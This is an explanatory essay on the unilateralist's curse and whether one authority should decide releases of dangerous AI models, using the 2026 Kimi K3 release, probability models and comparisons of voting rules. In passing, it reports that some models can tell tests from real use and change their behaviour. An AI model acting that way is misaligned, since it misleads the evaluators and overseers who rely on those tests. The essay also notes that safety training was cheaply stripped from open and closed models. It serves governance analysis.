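# The unilateralist's curse and the case for one authority over releases of dangerous AI

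## What is the unilateralist's curse, and when does releasing an AI model fall under it?

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of an action to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning actors can take it alone, based on its own judgement. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described the effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, using examples from geoengineering, biotechnology and the leaking of secrets. It now matters to AI governance because several companies can each publish a powerful model that nobody can later recall. If the most optimistic company ends up deciding for everyone, that is a reason to consider giving the decision to a single authority. The strength of that reason depends on which releases fall under the curse.

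The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 roughly fits the unilateralist's curse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept the weights of their strongest language models on private servers. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. That month the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented K3. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot's own benchmark results placed K3 generally ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) dates the publication of the weights to 27 July. From then on, anyone with enough hardware could run a model near the top of the field. One company's decision was enough to make weights of that class public, although three others had declined to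 publish theirs. This does not show that the release did more harm than good.

### How the most favourable estimate comes to decide

Suppose that each actor in a group wants to take a step only if it does more good than harm for everyone, and that each estimates the balance with some error. If the step is actually harmful, most of them will probably recognise this and refrain. But the step will still be taken if just one actor judges it too favourably by a wide enough margin, and the more actors there are, the more likely it is that one will. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that the group will act more often than is good for it, even though no member is selfish or biased towards action.

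In an invented example, five developers consider a release whose true value, on some scale, is −1. Their estimates are −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.6 and +0.2, which average −0.96, close to the true value. The four developers with negative estimates hold back, and the fifth publishes. Its error of 1.2 is hardly larger than the most pessimistic developer's error of 1.1 in the other direction, but only the upward error leads to a release. Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on why the pooled judgement of a large group tends to be right. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to move closer to the truth, but its highest estimate, which decides the outcome in the situations they study, tends to move further above it.

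The idea comes from the winner's curse in auction theory. Each bidder separately estimates what an item is worth, and the one with the highest estimate outbids the rest. If the average estimate is about right, the winner has paid too much. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that everyone else who might have wanted the item thought it was not worth the final price. Bidders who understand this problem offer less than their own estimate. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) applies the same correction to other decisions by asking actors to become less ready to act alone.

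A bidder in an auction wants a bargain for herself, whereas the unilateralist wants to do what is best for everyone. The two cases also differ in who bears the loss from a mistake. A bidder who overpays bears it herself, but a developer who misjudges a release spreads the harm to people who had no part in the decision and may have opposed it.

One of the historical examples in the 2016 paper is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the middle of the nineteenth century the country had virtually no wild rabbits, although many people were in a position to introduce them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly remarking that a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide some hunting. They multiplied and ruined farmland on a large scale. The harm is clear, but it is less clear that others disagreed with Austin, since the people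 who could have imported rabbits and did not may never have thought of it.

In the other example, only four governments seem to have known how the hydrogen bomb worked until the late 1970s, and each had decided to keep the mechanism secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and published it. They believed that secrecy let a security elite make nuclear policy without proper public scrutiny, and they judged that undermining it was worth the risk of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to acquire the weapon. This case fits the pattern of disagreement better than the rabbit example does, because the governments had deliberately chosen not to publish and the magazine's staff had public-spirited reasons for publishing. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publication was a mistake. Governments also guard such secrets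 for national advantage, so the four governments' decisions were not based only on judgments about the common good.

### The conditions, and how far AI releases meet them

The curse requires what Bostrom and colleagues call a unilateralist situation, in which each member of a group can take an action, or block it, whatever the others think. The definition includes blocking because the opposite problem can also occur. When a step needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic member decides and good steps fail, as can happen when one permanent member of the UN Security Council casts a veto.

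For AI releases, the group consists of the developers who hold a comparable model. A developer far ahead of all others is not in a unilateralist situation, even if its judgment is poor. Such leads tend to be short. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, put the leading closed models less than one year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. More than one company is also willing to publish its models. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, compares Moonshot's October model with a rival open model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek.

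The step must also have significant effects on others, so a release that could hurt only the company behind it would not qualify. Models that can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons easily meet this condition, because the victims could be people with no connection to the developer.

The curse also requires that the value of the step not depend on who takes it. Rabbits, for example, breed at the same rate whoever opens the cage. AI releases meet this condition only where the models are close substitutes, and the July case is weaker than it first looks because K3 lagged behind the top US models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports an overall score of 32.2 per cent for K3, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top US models. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes a similar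 lag in mathematics. Publishing K3 was therefore a smaller step than publishing Claude Fable 5 would have been, so the American companies' refusal to publish their own models is little evidence of how they would have judged a release of K3.

Finally, the actors must judge separately, and their judgements must be fallible. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang adds that Anthropic, after extensive testing, could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer deciding on such evidence is partly guessing, and another developer can guess differently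 in good faith.

The benefits of releasing a model are as hard to weigh as the dangers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists four: outsiders can scrutinise the model, researchers can study it, more people can adopt and build on it, and power over AI spreads beyond a few countries and laboratories. Somebody who highly values spreading that power will publish a model that somebody else would keep closed. Companies differ on this, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) places Anthropic and OpenAI on the side of closed frontier models, and the chipmaker NVIDIA, Meta and the model-hosting company Hugging Face on the side of open ones.

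The two sides are not so clearly divided, however. In July 2026 Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that all three still depend on closed models for their business. Anthropic's objection is also limited. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denies that his company ever sought a ban. Much of the dispute is therefore over which models are dangerous, and well-meaning actors can differ in how they estimate that.

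### What a developer can take back

The unilateralist's curse can arise even when an action is reversible. Bostrom and colleagues chose examples that are probably irreversible because the problem is more severe there, but they find a milder form of it in actions that people can undo. Undoing an action takes resources, the damage may happen before anybody notices it, and actors who disagree may keep reversing one another's work. The form of an AI release therefore affects how much harm the curse does more than whether it arises.

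Under hosted access, people use a model through an app or a programming interface, while its weights stay on servers that the developer controls. The developer can watch for misuse, tighten the safety filters, cut off a customer or, as Zhang notes, shut the whole system down. An open-weight release puts the weights on the internet, where anyone can download them, run the model privately and fine-tune it (train it further on new material). The developer can't see what these users do with it.

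Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can still delete the file, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Deletion does not stop a determined person from finding a copy that someone else has saved or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot repair a fault by issuing a new version, since nobody has to install it.

The safeguards a developer trained into the model do not last long either. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. The same review cites a team that removed protections from a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service. Hosting a model therefore does not guarantee that no one will tamper with it, but the developer can close a fine-tuning service that is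 being misused.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists ways in which a well-resourced adversary may get round the restrictions on a hosted model: stealing the weights, buying access through intermediaries, or training another model on the hosted model's answers, which practitioners call distillation. Users also keep whatever they learned before the developer cut them off. The developer can still withdraw the service, which it cannot do after an open-weight release.

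### Which decisions qualify

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of the curse, provided that other developers hold models of similar ability. Publishing a dangerous method also qualifies, such as one that lets others build a hazardous capability into their own systems. This resembles publishing the hydrogen bomb article and is just as irreversible, because readers will already know the method.

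Opening a capability to everyone through hosted access also falls under the unilateralist's curse, in a milder, reversible form. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of AI release, distinguishes this kind of public release from a limited pre-release. A public release gives the newest model to defenders and attackers at once, whereas a pre-release gives it only to defenders and leaves attackers a generation behind. According to Zhang, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from public release because of the model's cyber capabilities. Such caution protects the public only until another company has an equally capable model and judges the risks to be lower. More such decisions are coming. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies were worried about releasing models they had already built.

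A situation can meet every condition for the curse and still do little damage. Armstrong gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria molecule by computer screening, sees signs of side effects, and passes it on anyway. The researcher is probably right to do so, because drug development has many later stages that exist to catch such dangers. Armstrong argues that the curse deserves most attention where no such stages exist: in new technologies, in poorly regulated fields, and where there is a small chance of an extreme disaster. In 2016 he said that future AI fit all three descriptions, and he expressly excluded the AI of that time. An open-weight release fits well, since there is no later stage at which the developer or anyone else could stop the model.

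### Two problems that resemble the curse

Racing for advantage is a more familiar worry about AI developers than the unilateralist's curse. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a paper on how parties might share one AI system, describes two nations that cannot agree on joint ownership, so each builds its own system under time pressure and has less time to make it safe. Both nations care a great deal about who finishes first, so the value of acting depends on who acts. The unilateralist's curse would remain even if all the actors cared only about the common good and so had no prize to race for. It would vanish if they all had the same correct estimate of the dangers, but the race could go on.

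Profit can lead to a bad release even without a race. Commey writes a private laboratory's payoff as U = π − χJ, where π is the profit from a given form of release, J is the harm it causes over time, with later harm discounted, and χ is the share of that harm that the laboratory takes into account. A laboratory with χ = 0.1 counts only a tenth of the harm, so it may publish a model that it correctly believes to be damaging, and a better estimate would not change its mind. Moonshot had commercial reasons to release K3. Krywko quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who explains that open weights let a company short of advanced chips spread its model through other firms' computing capacity while still selling access itself. To the extent that such reasons drove Moonshot's decision, the K3 release is not an example of the curse, which concerns errors about what is good for everyone.

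The unilateralist's curse also differs from the risk that comes with each new AI system. Suppose that every advanced system has a 5 per cent chance of going badly wrong, independently of the others. With three systems the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, and with ten it is about 40 per cent. As with the curse, more developers can mean more danger, but here that is true even if they all agree on the 5 per cent figure and are right. A single company that built all ten systems would run the same 40 per cent risk. The curse applies when ten developers all hold equivalent weights of one dangerous model. The first publication brings about more or less the whole hazard, and having more developers raises the chance that one of them will misjudge it and publish.

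## How likely is a mistaken release as the number of developers grows?

Bostrom and colleagues use three quantities to calculate how fast the danger rises with each extra developer. V* is the true value of the release, which is the good it does minus the harm, so it is negative when the harm is greater. N is the number of actors who could each carry out the release. F is the distribution of errors in their estimates of V*. F(d) is the probability that an actor's error is d or less, and a positive error means that the actor overrates the release.

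An actor's estimate is V* plus its error, and the actor publishes whenever this sum is above zero. For a harmful release, the error must therefore exceed −V*, which is a positive number. If V* is −1, for example, only an actor that overrates the release by more than 1 will publish. The probability of such an error is 1 − F(−V*), and the probability that the actor holds back is F(−V*). If the actors' errors are independent, the probability that all of them hold back is the product of N such terms, F(−V*)^N. In every other case somebody publishes, so the chance of a mistaken release is:

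P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose that errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so that about two thirds of estimates fall within 1 of the truth. A single actor facing a release with V* = −1 then has a 15.9 per cent chance of publishing it by mistake. With two actors the chance that somebody does so is 29.2 per cent, with four 49.9 per cent, with five 57.8 per cent and with ten 82.2 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues round the figure for four and describe it as passing 50 per cent. The actors in the larger groups are no less careful than the lone one, since each still has a 15.9 per cent chance of going wrong. The same calculation gives these results for milder and more serious harm:

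| Actors | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 | V* = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 52.2% | 29.2% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 49.9% | 8.8% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 10.9% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 82.2% | 20.6% | 1.3% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 90.0% | 12.6% |

In every column, the chance of a mistaken release approaches 100 per cent as the number of actors grows. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, proves that this always happens unless errors have an upper limit and the harm is greater than that limit. In that case, nobody misjudges the release badly enough to publish it. A normal distribution of errors has no such limit.

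Underestimating a release's value does much less damage. When a release is beneficial, with V* = +1, a single actor wrongly holds back 15.9 per cent of the time. Five independent actors miss the release only if all five wrongly hold back, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. A larger group therefore makes more mistaken releases but misses fewer beneficial ones.

### Harm relative to the size of the error

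The curse is strongest for releases that are only mildly harmful. With five actors, the chance of a mistaken release drops from 57.8 per cent at V* = −1 to 10.9 per cent at −2 and 0.7 per cent at −3, because someone has to make a larger error of judgement each time. With a hundred actors, the chance at −2 rises to 90 per cent. The chance reaches 50 per cent with about 4 actors at −1, 30 at −2 and 510 at −3. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on a related problem in choosing between options, reports that the highest of 30 estimates overshoots by about two standard deviations, which matches the figure of 30 actors at −2.

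The strongest models cost so much to build that a hundred developers are unlikely to have them at the same time. But a capability that only four companies have today may spread to many more as it gets cheaper. Armstrong makes this point about geoengineering. Pumping sulphates into the stratosphere costs so little that most cities could probably afford it, and with that many possible actors, somebody will almost certainly start.

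The most likely mistaken releases do little harm. The average loss is the size of the harm multiplied by the chance of a mistaken release. With five actors, it is about 0.1 at V* = −0.1, where somebody nearly always publishes but little harm follows. It peaks near −1, where it is 0.58 and the harm is about as large as a typical error, then falls to 0.22 at −2 and 0.02 at −3. With a hundred actors the peak moves to about −2, so a larger group makes mistakes that are more harmful as well as more frequent.

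These results depend on the size of the harm relative to the size of the error. If the errors have a standard deviation of σ, then F(−V*) = Φ(−V*/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With five developers, V* = −2 and σ = 1, the chance of a mistaken release is 10.9 per cent. If the capability is harder to assess and σ = 2, the ratio V*/σ is back at −1 and the chance rises to 57.8 per cent, although the release is no more harmful. The worst case is therefore a very harmful capability that developers understand poorly.

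Armstrong expects this problem with small risks of extreme disaster. There is little data on these risks, so conclusions depend heavily on the model each actor uses to estimate them. Different actors then reach very different views, which he says makes the curse stronger. The way developers test for dangerous capabilities can also make their errors larger. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies increasingly rely on outside evaluators before deployment. Those evaluators often get limited access to the AI model, limited information and little time, which can make their results less rigorous.

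The low figures for very harmful releases also depend on the shape of the bell curve, which makes large errors extremely rare. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. With the same standard deviation and five actors, it lowers the chance of a mistaken release at V* = −1 from 57.8 to 47.7 per cent, but raises it at −3 from 0.7 to 3.5 per cent. It is hard to tell from a handful of past releases which curve is right, so the low figures for very harmful releases are the least reliable in the table.

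Developers may also differ in accuracy. Suppose that V* = −1, that four careful developers make errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that a fifth makes errors with a standard deviation of 2. Each careful developer has a 2.3 per cent chance of publishing by mistake, and the fifth has a 30.9 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of the five does so is 36.9 per cent. Even if the four careful developers became infallible, that chance would fall only to 30.9 per cent.

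### When developers make the same mistakes

So far, one developer's error has revealed nothing about another's. In practice their errors probably overlap. A standard way to represent this is to split each error into a shared part and a private part, as Ivanchenko and Yamnenko (2026), in *Dunnett's and Tukey's procedures under mixed model covariance structures*, do for a different purpose, the comparison of several treatments with one control. For errors with a standard deviation of 1, the split is:

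error of actor i = √ρ·z + √(1−ρ)·vᵢ

Here z is the same for everyone, vᵢ belongs to actor i alone, and all of them are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The number ρ is the correlation between any two actors' errors. At ρ = 0 the errors are independent, and at ρ = 1 everybody makes the same error. For any given z, an actor holds back if its private part is no more than (−V* − √ρ·z)/√(1−ρ). The private parts are independent, so the probabilities multiply as before. Averaging over all possible values of z, which the symbol E_z stands for, gives:

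P = 1 − E_z[Φ((−V* − √ρ·z)/√(1−ρ))^N]

With ten actors and V* = −1, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the chance of a mistaken release from 82 to about 54 per cent, which is about the same risk as with four or five independent actors. A correlation of 0.9 lowers it to about 30 per cent, and a correlation of 1 lowers it to 15.9 per cent, the figure for a single actor. Correlation helps less when the release is more harmful. At V* = −2, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the chance for ten actors from 20.6 to about 13 per cent, about the same as for six independent actors.

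The figure of 54 per cent is an average over very different situations. If z is +1, every developer's estimate rises by about 0.7 and the chance of a mistaken release is 98 per cent. If z is −1, the chance is about 8 per cent. Correlation also makes it far more likely that all the developers are wrong together. All ten would judge a release with V* = −1 to be beneficial about once in 100 million cases if their errors were independent, but about once in 200 with a correlation of 0.5. In those cases, a developer that asked the other nine for advice would find that they all agreed with its mistaken judgement.

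Shared tests are one likely source of correlation, because developers that use the same benchmark can be misled by the same faults. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies and governments rely partly on benchmarks and other evaluations for highly consequential release decisions, although it can be hard to judge whether these tests are valid. One provider's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes common public benchmarks as useful because they make models easier to compare. One such benchmark is WMDP, a proxy test for hazardous knowledge.

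Zhang describes a case where this could matter. In August 2025, OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on practical knowledge and troubleshooting related to biological risks. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot had similar scores. If the test overestimated or underestimated the danger of one model, it probably did the same for the others.

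It is hard to know in advance whether a test will overstate or understate a dangerous ability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) explains that an AI agent can excel on a benchmark without having the ability it is meant to measure, or have the ability and fail for incidental reasons. A test that understates a dangerous ability makes mistaken releases more likely across the whole field, while one that overstates it makes missed releases more likely.

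Researchers also learn from much the same papers and methods, and those who use AI models to help with evaluations may repeat the models' shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random guesses. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

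In another test, reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right. Neither test measured how companies judge releases, so neither gives a value for ρ, but both show that judgements from separate companies' systems may be far from independent.

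Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with the same structure as the curse, since an applicant needs only one firm to say yes. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms had unrelated preferences, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, about 20 per cent got none. Some of that agreement must come from real differences between applicants rather than shared error. Still, the simulation shows that a formula that assumes independence can be badly wrong when the judges are alike.

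Errors can also run in opposite directions. If one group of developers tends to overrate a release when another underrates it, the highest estimate will usually be higher than if their errors were independent. *Allocating Variance to Maximize Expectation* (2025) proves that no pattern of correlation between normal errors can raise the chance of a mistaken release to more than about 1.58 times its value with independent errors. For five developers at V* = −1, adding the 15.9 per cent chance for each gives a tighter limit of 79 per cent, compared with 57.8 per cent if their errors are independent.

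### Estimates that lean one way

Unlike a shared error, which varies from one release to the next, a bias consistently shifts estimates in the same direction. If every developer overrates releases by 0.5, the chance of a mistaken release at V* = −1 rises from 15.9 to 30.9 per cent with one developer and from 57.8 to 84.2 per cent with five. Reducing the number of developers would not correct this bias. In the notes to their 2013 paper, Bostrom and colleagues treat such optimism as a separate problem from the curse, because it can lead even a lone actor to take a very harmful step.

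Developers that profit from publishing have an obvious reason to be optimistic. Misleading test results may also make developers too optimistic. AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* warns that some models can now tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. If such a model behaves better during tests, everyone who relies on those tests will underestimate the danger.

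Pessimism lowers the risk but does not stop it from growing with N. If estimates are on average 0.5 too low, the chance of a mistaken release at V* = −1 is 6.7 per cent for one developer, 29.2 per cent for five and 49.9 per cent for ten. Pessimistic developers also miss good releases, and here a larger group helps. If a release would do some good (V* = +0.5) but estimates are on average 1 too low, a lone developer would publish it only 31 per cent of the time, while at least one of five would do so 84 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse can offset pessimism in this way, though they suspect that such cases are rare.

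### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, an actor publishes as soon as its own estimate is above zero. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. Everyone who could make a risky event happen had the same goal but different information. People often acted when the expected benefit was only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more, and this usually led them to act too often. But they also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. The few companies with frontier models are in a similar position, so the formula may overstate how readily they publish.

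P may also understate the danger over time, because it applies to a single release that each developer considers once. If five developers face five separate decisions at V* = −2 and make fresh errors each time, the chance of at least one mistaken release is about 44 per cent, not 10.9 per cent. A developer that decides against publishing can also reconsider a few months later, which gives it another chance to overrate the release.

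V* can change while developers wait. Commey points out that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a similar capability. His baseline assumes that sophisticated adversaries would find an adequate substitute after about 1.05 years on average, and defenders after about 1.43 years. On those assumptions, many of a release's harms and benefits would have come anyway, but later. If a rival has already published an equivalent model, a second release may add very little of either.

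Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real actors may start from different assumptions, share some of their information and not know how many others could act. Armstrong adds that existing institutions restrain some actors. He doubts that a single city would start a geoengineering project over the objections of the rest of the world, because countries usually settle such matters through long negotiations, where they exchange information and learn how others estimate the benefits. The actors in the formula, by contrast, decide without communicating.

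## Does the model favour one decider over a group?

A release authority would move the decision from the developers to one body. The model of the curse can isolate the effect of this change by keeping the actors and their fallible estimates the same and varying only the rule for turning estimates into a decision. A single decider can then be compared with other rules.

A rule that stops harmful releases may also stop useful ones, so a fair test includes both. Bostrom and colleagues let the true value V* vary from one release to the next. V* follows a standard normal distribution, as the errors do, so half of possible releases would do good and half harm. A rule's score is the average value of its decisions, where a release counts as V* and a refusal as zero. Somebody who always knew the true value would release the good half, stop the rest and score 0.40, the highest possible score.

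### One decider against five

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the single decider with a deliberately silly rule, under which the tallest person able to take the step does so if she thinks its value is above zero, and everybody else does nothing. Any other arbitrary way of choosing the decider would work equally well, because an arbitrary person's estimate, unlike the highest of five estimates, is as likely to be too low as too high.

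The 2016 paper plots the results of several rules at each true value. Averaging over all true values in the same model gives these scores:

| Rule | Expected value per decision |
|---|---|
| Never release | 0 |
| Ten actors, each acting alone | 0.14 |
| Five actors, each acting alone | 0.21 |
| Two actors, each acting alone | 0.28 |
| One decider | 0.28 |
| Five actors using the best threshold | 0.33 |
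| Majority vote of five | 0.35 |
| Average of all five estimates | 0.36 |
| Perfect knowledge | 0.40 |

A single decider recovers a little over a third of what five actors lose when each acts alone, while a majority vote recovers about three quarters. Having one decider removes the bias towards release but ignores four of the five estimates. The error in one estimate has a standard deviation of 1, compared with 0.45 for the average of all five.

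The table also shows that one decider does no better than two actors who each act alone. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, explain why with the case of two people who judge projects. More bad projects get through if either person can approve them, while more good projects are rejected if both must agree. The two arrangements differ only when the judges disagree, so the better one depends on whether a project with a split verdict is worth having on average. Here, good and bad releases are equally common and the errors are symmetrical, so a split verdict has an average value of zero, and adding a second actor who can publish alone does neither good nor harm overall.

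A third actor does lower the score, to 0.26, because it changes the outcome only when the other two have decided against the release, and a release that two of three actors oppose is harmful on average. A fourth lowers it to 0.23. Appointing one decider therefore doesn't raise the score when two developers hold a capability and raises it very little when three do, but doubles it when ten do.

A vote takes more work than a single decision, because five people have to evaluate each release. The vote beats one decider by 0.07, which is about 0.017 for each of the four extra evaluations, or roughly 2 per cent of the value of an average good release. A vote would not be worthwhile if the effort of each extra evaluation outweighed that gain. Developers already test their own AI models, so some of these evaluations would take place anyway.

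### Raising the bar instead of appointing a decider

The threshold rule is the counterpart of the lower bids that protect against the winner's curse. Each actor publishes only if its estimate exceeds a margin T, which rises with the number of actors. An actor holds back with probability F(T − V*), so the expected value for N actors is:

∫ V · φ(V) · [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV

Here φ(V) is the standard normal density, which weights each possible true value V. The best threshold is the T that maximizes this sum. Bostrom and colleagues put it at 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. For five it is about 1.1.

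These thresholds make sense once an actor considers when its decision matters. If another actor publishes, the first actor's choice changes nothing, so it should decide as if nobody else will publish. For example, one of two actors might estimate a release's value at 0.54. Half of all releases are harmful, and the estimate's error varies as much as the true value does, so from this estimate alone the expected value is only about 0.27. Once the actor also assumes that the other's estimate is below 0.54, the expected value falls to zero. It is therefore indifferent at 0.54 and should publish only if its estimate is higher.

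With this rule, the score rises from 0.28 for one actor to 0.31 for two and 0.33 for five, because several actors assess a good release and only one has to approve it. The actors don't need to communicate or answer to an authority. They need to know roughly how many others could act, but a wrong guess does not necessarily remove the advantage. If five actors each believe there are only two of them and set the bar at 0.54, they still score 0.29, slightly more than one decider.

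Actors who want the best for everyone also have no reason to abandon the rule. In a note to their 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong that when identical actors share one goal, a strategy that is best for all of them to follow is an equilibrium, meaning that none of them can improve the outcome by deviating alone.

The essay *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse applies only to naive actors. It considers altruists who each receive a favourable or unfavourable signal about a risky publication. If everyone publishes on a favourable signal, silence from all the others means that they received unfavourable ones, so a rational actor with a favourable signal stays silent too. But if everyone reasons this way, the others' silence reveals nothing, and the actor should trust its own signal. The essay's solution is for each actor to publish on a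 favourable signal only some of the time, with a probability of about 15 per cent for 15 actors whose signals are right 75 per cent of the time.

Careful reasoning by isolated actors stops the chance of a mistake from climbing towards certainty, but it is a weak substitute for pooling what they know. By the essay's formulas, the 15 actors publish a harmful paper about 43 per cent of the time and fail to publish a good one about 18 per cent of the time. A majority vote among them is wrong in only 1.7 per cent of cases.

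People do not seem to demand enough extra confidence before acting as their group grows. In an experiment by Lewis and colleagues, a group opens a default box unless at least one member, acting on a private clue, insists on the other. *Unilateralist*, a student simulation of that game by Baldava, uses curves fitted to the experimental data. In the low-stakes version, people in a group of five insist once they are about 76 per cent confident, when the best threshold would be about 83 per cent. In a group of fifty, they insist at about 77 per cent, when the best threshold would be about 97 per cent. Players are roughly as cautious as they should be in a group of three, but far too bold in a large group.

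### Mistaken releases and missed ones

A single score doesn't show which kind of mistake a rule makes, so the next table gives the chance of a mistaken release when V* = −1 and the chance of a missed release when V* = +1. Every row has five actors except the one for a single decider.

| Rule | Mistaken release | Missed release |
|---|---|---|
| Each acting alone | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| Best threshold | about 8% | about 5% |
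| One decider | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Average of all estimates | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Unanimous consent | 0.01% | 57.8% |

A majority vote beats one decider on both counts. The group makes a mistake only if at least three of the five make it, which rarely happens when their errors are independent. Bostrom and colleagues add that a vote in effect follows the middle estimate, so one wildly wrong member can do little damage. If the tallest person decides, that person's errors and biases directly affect the decision.

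Requiring unanimous consent prevents nearly every mistaken release at this level of harm, but it also blocks 57.8 per cent of releases with a value of +1. Its expected value is 0.21, the same as when everybody acts alone. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this reverse form of the curse with a Norse myth in which the god Baldr may leave the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him, but has to stay because one giantess refuses.

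The reversed curse can arise if five governments each set up a release authority and a developer needs permission from all of them, because each authority can then veto a release. A similar problem arises with property. *Symmetric Tragedies* (Buchanan and Yoon, 2000) finds that people use a resource too little when several owners can each bar others from using it. In the model of *On the Optimal Majority Rule*, a group considers proposals one at a time until enough members approve one. Requiring unanimity, which gives every member a veto, causes excessive delay, while requiring too few votes lets poor proposals through.

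Vetoes may not even protect against mistaken releases as well as the table suggests. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, study juries that must agree unanimously to convict. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, and a juror who realises this may treat their agreement as evidence of guilt and vote to convict despite doubts. Unanimity can then produce many wrongful convictions and many wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury may even be more likely to convict an innocent person. A veto holder could reason the same way and approve a model that it would have blocked on its own evidence.

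Between one approval and five lie the intermediate rules. If a release needs two votes out of five, the expected value is 0.32. It rises to 0.35 with three votes, then falls back to 0.32 with four and 0.21 with five. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, prove that a simple majority is best when members are equally prone to both kinds of error and an unscreened project is worth nothing on average. Both conditions hold here. When bad projects are more common or more costly, a committee may need more votes. Sah and Stiglitz measure this with the ratio:

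β = (1 − α)z₂ / αz₁

where α is the share of good projects, z₁ is the gain from a good one and z₂ is the loss from a bad one. Suppose that each of five members is right about a release 84.1 per cent of the time, as the actors are at V* = ±1. Three votes are then best as long as β is between about 0.2 and 5.3. Above 5.3 the committee should require four votes, and above about 149 it should require all five. If half of all releases are harmful and a harmful one does ten times as much damage as a good one does good, β is 10 and the right number is four.

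A single decider also does worse when releases are more dangerous on average. If the true values average −1 instead of zero, a decider who releases whenever its estimate is positive scores −0.02, slightly worse than never releasing anything. A majority vote still scores 0.05. The decider can raise its score to about 0.03 by releasing only when its estimate is above 1, but this is still lower than the vote's score.

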